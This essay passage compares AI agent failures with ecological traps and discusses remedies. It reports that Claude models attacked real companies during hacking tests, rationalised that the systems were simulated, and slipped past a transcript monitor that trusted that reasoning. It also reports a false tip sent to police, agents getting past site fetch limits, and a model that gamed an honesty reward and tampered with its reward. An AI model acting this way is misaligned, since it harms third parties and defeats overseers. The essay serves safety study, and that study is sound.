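| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real | 0% |

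The figures cannot be compared between models because "carried on" covers different actions over different numbers of steps. For Mythos 5, 0% means only that it abandoned its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the software.

The added signs of reality made Mythos 5 more likely to write, just before it committed to its plan, that its target might be real. The share of reruns in which it did so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it was no less likely to act.

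A reminder to keep to the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continues partly because it has already started.

### Were the models in a trap?

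The false statement that the model had no internet access is the best reason to compare these incidents with ecological traps. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet connection, and their instructions say so, so the statement was normally a reliable cue that anything the model could reach was part of the exercise. When the connection was left open, the cue stayed the same but the outcome of relying on it changed, as happens when foresters spray a wood and leave no visible trace.

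In this incident, however, there were signs that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to separate copies of the same model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized only three results, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. It later thought the security scanners that installed its software were part of the exercise.

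Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic also found recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. When its researchers paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan and asked about the consequences, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the software, it almost never did.

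The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as private and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it had doubts it had not written down, but those tools can produce false explanations.

Neither ignorance nor indifference fully explains Mythos 5's behavior. It did not need to be told that harming real companies was wrong, since it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. But it carried on until then by explaining away weaker evidence, whereas a mayfly on asphalt has no such evidence to explain away.

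Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise, because it was reachable and had the right name. Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on the model's behavior, while evidence that access was forbidden had a large effect. This is closer to an ecological trap, in which an agent follows a familiar cue and lacks a crucial fact. But the model could easily have questioned its assumption, and it did so in only 1.5% of reruns.

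The research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. When a copy of the model was shown the same observations separately, it judged 66% of them to be signs of a real system, compared with the 31% the model had judged that way during the run. In its July report, Anthropic took some comfort that this model, the newest of the three it then described, had stopped by itself. In reruns, however, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, which suggests that the original stop was partly luck.

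The model was much more likely to stop when its instructions allowed it to. In another experiment, they said that it could end the task without penalty if the test environment failed, and it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up even without being told this. An agent is in a trap only if it has a better option, and both models had one because they could have done nothing.

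### Causes and replications

Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. The model may have learned it from simulated websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the setting was simulated. This was true in training, and nobody was harmed. A model trained mostly in simulations may be too quick to conclude that it is in one. This would resemble an ecological trap, because the assumption was safe in training.

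The training records give this explanation only limited support. In the group of tasks where such behaviour was most common, it fell from about 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% near the end, so training does not seem to have encouraged it. Opus 5, a later model, still had a rate of about 0.21% late in its training, yet behaved better than Mythos 5 in most of Anthropic's tests.

There is better evidence about the effect of leaving one type of task out of training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained Mythos 5 more training on impossible tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while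 the released version scored 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

If a model can complete every training task within the rules, "finish the task" and "finish the task if the rules allow it" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different behavior only when a task can't be completed within the rules.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, it could complete an ordinary programming task only by probing or breaking out of its test environment.

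| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out in the programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the others in the hacking exercise. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, improved on it but did not beat some older models. The newer models improved more clearly in the programming tasks.

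These rates don't show how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that acted harmfully in the hacking exercise had also written that at least part of the situation was fake. The exercise shows what models do when they conclude that nobody real is involved. Because they were right this time, it shows less about how often they would reach that conclusion wrongly.

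### Outside assessments and a contrasting case

Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for a separate investigation of the incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

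The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that Mythos 5 behaved "exactly as instructed, on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence". This is mostly right, but "exactly as instructed" is a slight overstatement. The model's instructions were to attack a fictional company. They did not include attacking anyone else, but they also did not specify which systems were off limits.

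A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the harm did not depend on a mistaken internet connection. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a public software project.

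XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they notice they are being tested. If the newer models are responding to signs of a test, those signs are another cue, and the models might not behave as well without them.

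### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given it the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026).

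A spam filter caught the AI model's false tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action. It describes these actions as much less severe than the hacking incidents and says the known cases had minimal effects. Anderson also describes a model that sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

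Filling in a form for practice is harmless if no one receives it, but on a live website it can waste a detective's time or mislead a murder investigation. The similarity to an ecological trap is limited, though, because Anthropic deliberately ran the exercise on real pages, and the subject of the page was itself a reason not to invent an answer.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What changed | Misleading cue | Who could have noticed | Evidence available to the system |
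|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The flight path | An error, taken as a sign of a random hardware fault | The engineers, by testing the planned flight path | It measured the higher speed but had no way to interpret it |
| Sepsis alert | The patients and the disease | A high score, if staff took it to mean bacterial sepsis | Hospital staff, who did notice the extra alerts | Patients' data, but no measure of whether its alerts still helped |
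| Opus 4.7 | An internet connection that should have been closed | A matching name and a reachable system | Anthropic and its testing partner | It recognized a real company but did not check for permission |
| Mythos 5 | The same | The statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic and its testing partner | Strong evidence, which it explained away |
| Research model | The same, and the loss of its target | The same statement | Anthropic and its testing partner | Mixed evidence, which it misjudged before eventually stopping |
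| Early Opus 4.6 | The same, and the loss of its target | The assumption that reachable systems belonged to the exercise | Anthropic and its testing partner | It briefly considered that the systems might be unrelated |
| False tip | A practice task took place on a live police page | A form that invited an answer | Anthropic, when choosing the pages | The page concerned real murders |

The sepsis alert is the only case in which people noticed the problem early and switched the system off. The alerts interrupted nurses, who could complain to the hospital, which controlled the system. The companies that the Claude models broke into were in a worse position, since neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

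An automatic monitor might not have helped with Mythos 5 either. Anthropic later tested one that reads transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning that accompanied the harmful actions falsely described everything as simulated, and the monitor missed them because it relied on that description. Anthropic has since added monitors that can block such actions as they happen, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

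## Preventing and repairing such failures in AI

### Training on distinguishing situations

The parcel robot learned to follow the brightest lamp because this earned full marks in every training hall. If some halls had had the brightest lamp away from the bench, following it would have lost points there. Training quolls on small toads works similarly because the animal meets the misleading cue while it can still survive the mistake.

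But engineers who don't suspect the lamp have no reason to move it. If a computer generates thousands of halls at random, a few may separate the lamp from the bench by chance, but they will hardly affect the robot's average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train on regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there:

regret(π, θ) = V(best, θ) − V(π, θ).

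The table gives the regret of a robot that always goes to the brightest lamp.

| Training hall | Share of halls | Best possible score | Lamp robot's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench under the brightest lamp | 98% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brightest lamp elsewhere | 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bench behind a locked door | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's average regret is only 0.01, so training on the average score would do little to correct it. Minimax regret training minimizes the largest regret instead. A program tests the current robot in many halls, estimates its regret in each and picks the halls where regret is largest. The robot practises in those halls, and the program tests it again. The lamp robot would keep facing halls with the lamp in the wrong place until it learned to go to the bench. If the program picked the halls with the lowest scores, the robot might waste time in halls with locked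 doors, where no robot can do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimax regret training protects against every change in the mix of levels. If policies can see which level they are in, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so its largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however common each level becomes. In the earlier example with ε = 0.02, training on the average score could accept a robot that later lost more than 0.45 per warehouse, while minimax regret training would accept only robots that lose 0.02 or less.

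The guarantee assumes that the program always finds the levels with the largest regret. To see how well real methods do this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. Training on the average score produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in two kinds of maze, and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods usually avoided it even when distinguishing levels were rarer. The best one stored high-regret levels, made small edits to create similar ones, and used the highest possible score in each. It worked well even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

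That method could calculate the highest possible score because the mazes were simple. In most real tasks, a program has to estimate that score, for example from the best score so far. Estimating it failed in a maze where the mouse earned points by opening chests with keys. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom did well there by chance. The program therefore underestimated both the highest possible score and the regret, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, and they could not find any if neither the random generator nor the edits produced one.

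Even a perfect search needs a correct way to score the levels it finds. An objective that engineers wrote for ordinary levels may be wrong in unusual ones. The agent must also be able to tell levels apart, unlike the bird that can't distinguish a sprayed wood from an unsprayed one.

A language model can also help find the missing situations. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 how an agent behaved in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified the possibility that the agent might be learning to reach that location instead of the cheese. GPT-4 then compared pairs of the agent's routes through mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the researchers turned its preferences into a new reward for further training in the original mazes.

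This improved the agent's results in seven of the settings tested, which differed in how far from the corner the cheese could be in training. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 had identified the problem, but in those mazes an agent that preferred cheese would still take the same route as one that preferred the corner.

### Recognizing unfamiliar situations and asking for help

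Engineers cannot foresee every situation, so an agent may also need to recognize when it cannot handle one and ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and a second with the coin placed at random. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could ask the second, its mentor, to choose its next move.

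The agent asked a mentor for help whenever it was unusually unsure what to do. This helped it reach more coins, but it mostly asked at the end wall, after it had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried detectors that compared either each picture or the agent's internal summary of it with those from training. The results improved, but asking at random moments, which gave the mentor a chance to step in early, worked about as well as the better of these detectors and clearly better than asking when unsure.

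Trinh and colleagues tested how much better the agent could have done by training two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program that received the whole picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The program that received only the agent's internal summary asked more often without a coin in view (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent had learned to leave the coin out of its summary, even though the coin was the one feature that would have shown something was wrong.

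A trap can defeat a detector of novelty even if the agent discards nothing. Suppose a mistake costs 40 units and asking for help costs 4. If the agent's cue is right with probability p, it should ask whenever

(1 − p) × 40 > 4,

or whenever p is below 0.9. If the cue was right 95% of the time in training, acting alone loses 2 units on average and asking would be wasteful. If p falls to 0.6, acting alone loses 16 and the agent should ask every time. But the agent still relies on the old value of p, and a novelty detector corrects it only if something looks new. In the sprayed wood, nothing does.

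The theory of asking for help has the same difficulty. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that never sees the results of its actions and can learn only from a mentor. The paper assumes that the mentor's advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. This assumption fails in an ecological trap, where similar-looking situations call for different choices.

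Later experiments have not found a reliable rule for when an agent should ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. The agents had never worked with an expert in training and had to decide at each step whether to hand control to one. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

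Language-model agents also ask for missing information too rarely. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 programming and database tasks, removing three to five essential pieces of information from each or making them unclear. An agent could discover the gaps only as it worked, and it could ask a simulated colleague about them. With all the information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing pieces. They did even worse on the programming tasks.

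Asking about everything is not a solution either, because it wastes people's time. The benchmark therefore combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%. A smaller model trained with rewards based on this score asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases. An agent can therefore learn to ask about gaps, at least those it can discover.

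A company can't infer from a model's size or family when it will refer a decision to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted without human review. The thresholds of two models in the same family differed by 38 percentage points. The paper recommends measuring each model's threshold before deployment.

### Reading the objective as evidence

An agent could also treat its objective as a clue to what its designers wanted, instead of a complete statement of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) call this *Inverse Reward Design*. Their starting point is that designers choose an objective with particular surroundings in mind. If it produces good behaviour there, they have no reason to mention anything that those surroundings lack. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible goal is then

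P(goal | objective, setting) ∝ P(objective | goal, setting) × P(goal).

The first term on the right is the probability that designers with that goal would have written this objective for the original setting.

Suppose the parcel robot's objective rewards deliveries and gives no penalty for crossing wet paint. The new warehouse has wet paint on the floor, and a shortcut across it would save time worth 0.5 points. A robot that takes the objective literally crosses the paint. A more careful robot estimates, before seeing the objective, a 10% chance that its owners would mind the mess, in which case crossing would lose 10 points. If no training hall had wet paint, owners who minded and owners who didn't would have written the same objective, so seeing it leaves the chance at 10%. Crossing is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.5 points on average, so the careful robot goes round.

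If the training halls did have wet paint, the missing penalty is stronger evidence that the owners don't mind. Assuming owners who minded would have forgotten the penalty only 5% of the time, the chance that they mind is now 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.6%. Crossing is worth about 0.44 points, so the robot takes the shortcut. The robot's objective and the paint in front of it are the same in both cases, and only the setting in which its owners wrote the objective differs.

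Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated landscapes containing lava, which had been absent when the designer chose the objective. A robot that considered the possible goals and planned cautiously mostly avoided the lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) later described a method in which a computer looks for settings where the remaining possible goals would lead to different behaviour, then shows those settings to the designer before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that their training method could treat the goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels, where the written reward is least trustworthy.

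The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. The model's instructions did not prohibit attacking real companies, because the people who wrote them believed it could reach only simulated ones. The missing prohibition was therefore not evidence of permission.

None of the ecological rescues works like inverse reward design, because a mayfly cannot consult a statement of what her preference is for. Inverse reward design would not help the parcel robot, because the robot doesn't consult its objective after training. A system that does consult its objective still has to notice when something is new, and it may avoid harmless novelties along with dangerous ones. That would be a perceptual trap, like that of an animal that keeps fleeing from tourists.

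### Repairing the setting

Conservationists can shade a beachfront lamp or put a net over a pond without changing the animal. After the 2026 hacking incidents, Anthropic made similar repairs to its test environments. It paused the tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to adopt the same precautions:

- Block all internet access by default, and check before every test that it is blocked.
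- Let the model try to escape first, offline and under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models often look outside the exercise when it has none.
- State which systems and actions are permitted, in the form of instructions.
- Monitor the model during the test, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

Anthropic gives the example of telling an AI "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first instruction applies whether or not a connection is open, but the second describes the setting and becomes a misleading cue as soon as someone leaves a connection open.

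An experiment on one of the incidents supports several of these precautions. Anthropic reran part of the internal research model's transcript with only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real systems, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. A truthful description may therefore fail to stop a model that has an unsolvable task and no way to give up.

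In tests by Anthropic, the filters that ship with its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it examined in depth, and another set would have blocked two of them. These filters had been off so that testers could measure the models' full hacking ability.

Isolation cannot protect anyone when the task requires a connection, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test. In October, Anthropic reported other unintended actions on real websites. Models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Like shading lamps, cutting off access prevents the harm without changing the tendency behind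 it, so it works only while the barrier is in place.

A model's beliefs about a test's purpose also affect its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled obstacles such as warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A misleading description can therefore make a safety test's results unreliable, as well as cause an accident.

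### Monitoring outcomes instead of cues

If a cue looks the same but now leads to a different outcome, only information about outcomes can reveal the change. A monitor could check the last 20 decisions and raise an alarm if four or more turned out badly. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the alarm goes off by chance in only 1.6% of checks. If the cue's accuracy falls to 60%, the alarm goes off in 98.4% of checks.

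A smaller decline is harder to catch. In the earlier example with the 80% threshold, following the cue already does harm at 79%, but the monitor would raise the alarm in only about 63% of checks. Its owners could check more decisions at a time, but then more people might be harmed before the alarm.

OpenAI adopted a form of outcome monitoring after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. The new safeguards check what outcome the actions are "working toward", as well as whether each one is allowed. OpenAI also built tests from the failures it had seen, and reports that models with better results on these tests behaved more safely in real use.

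This kind of monitor still has to predict the outcome from the agent's actions, so it can also rely on misleading cues, such as Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated. Records from the systems the model broke into would have been better evidence, but they belonged to other companies.

Monitoring is also difficult when the system influences the outcome. If nurses respond to a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, it may be unclear whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. To discover that its high interest rates were causing defaults, the bank would have to compare its borrowers with similar ones who paid the ordinary rate.

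### Revalidation and fallbacks

When nobody sees the outcomes of individual decisions, or sees them only much later, the owners can retest the system at fixed intervals with cases from its current environment. If a change is equally likely at any time, a monthly test will detect it after about two weeks on average. Engineers could also retest whenever they know something has changed, such as a rocket's flight path.

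Anthropic's training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, provide some evidence for periodic checks. By spring 2026, the company was adding environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken or wrongly set up. It reinstated these environments only after they had been fixed and recertified.

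To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models behaved as badly. The experiment supports checking the environments, but Mythos 5 caused its incidents despite the checks. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

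When a test finds a fault in a system, developers can repair it only if they have something to use in the meantime. They can save earlier versions of the system to fall back on. The checkerspots of Schneider's Meadow had no such fallback. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and was adding needless caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, corrected the training environments and resumed training.

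An older version is a poor fallback if it has the same fault, as Ariane 5's backup unit did. The trolleys in the warehouse would be a better fallback for the parcel robot, because the people pushing them do not steer by the brightest lamp. But the company would have to maintain the trolleys and keep staff who could use them, even in years when the robot never failed. Permission to stop can also serve as a fallback, as it did for the research model once its target was gone.

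### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Developers can retrain a system in days or weeks and install the new policy in every copy, while a trapped population may need many generations to adapt. They can also tell a language model that its situation has changed, which conservationists can't do for a mayfly that mistakes a dry road for water. But the effect of such a message can wear off, as it did with Mythos 5.

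The owner of an AI system can also withdraw it, and has no reason to preserve it for its own sake the way conservationists preserve a species. This works only if the owner still controls the copies. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't recall or retrain the copies other people run.

Copies also lack the variation that evolutionary rescue depends on. Identical robots in identical warehouses will all go to the fire exit. Anthropic found a similar problem with Opus 4.7, which mistook the same real company for its fictional target in four separate runs. Asking a second copy to check the first would be weak protection against such an error.

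Copies can mislead one another by changing their surroundings. During its attack, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" on the company's system. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the type of exercise it was doing, and Anthropic suspects that other AI systems had left the accounts there. A later visitor could take them as proof that the company was part of the exercise. Young reef fish face a similar problem when they settle on dead coral because adults are already there.
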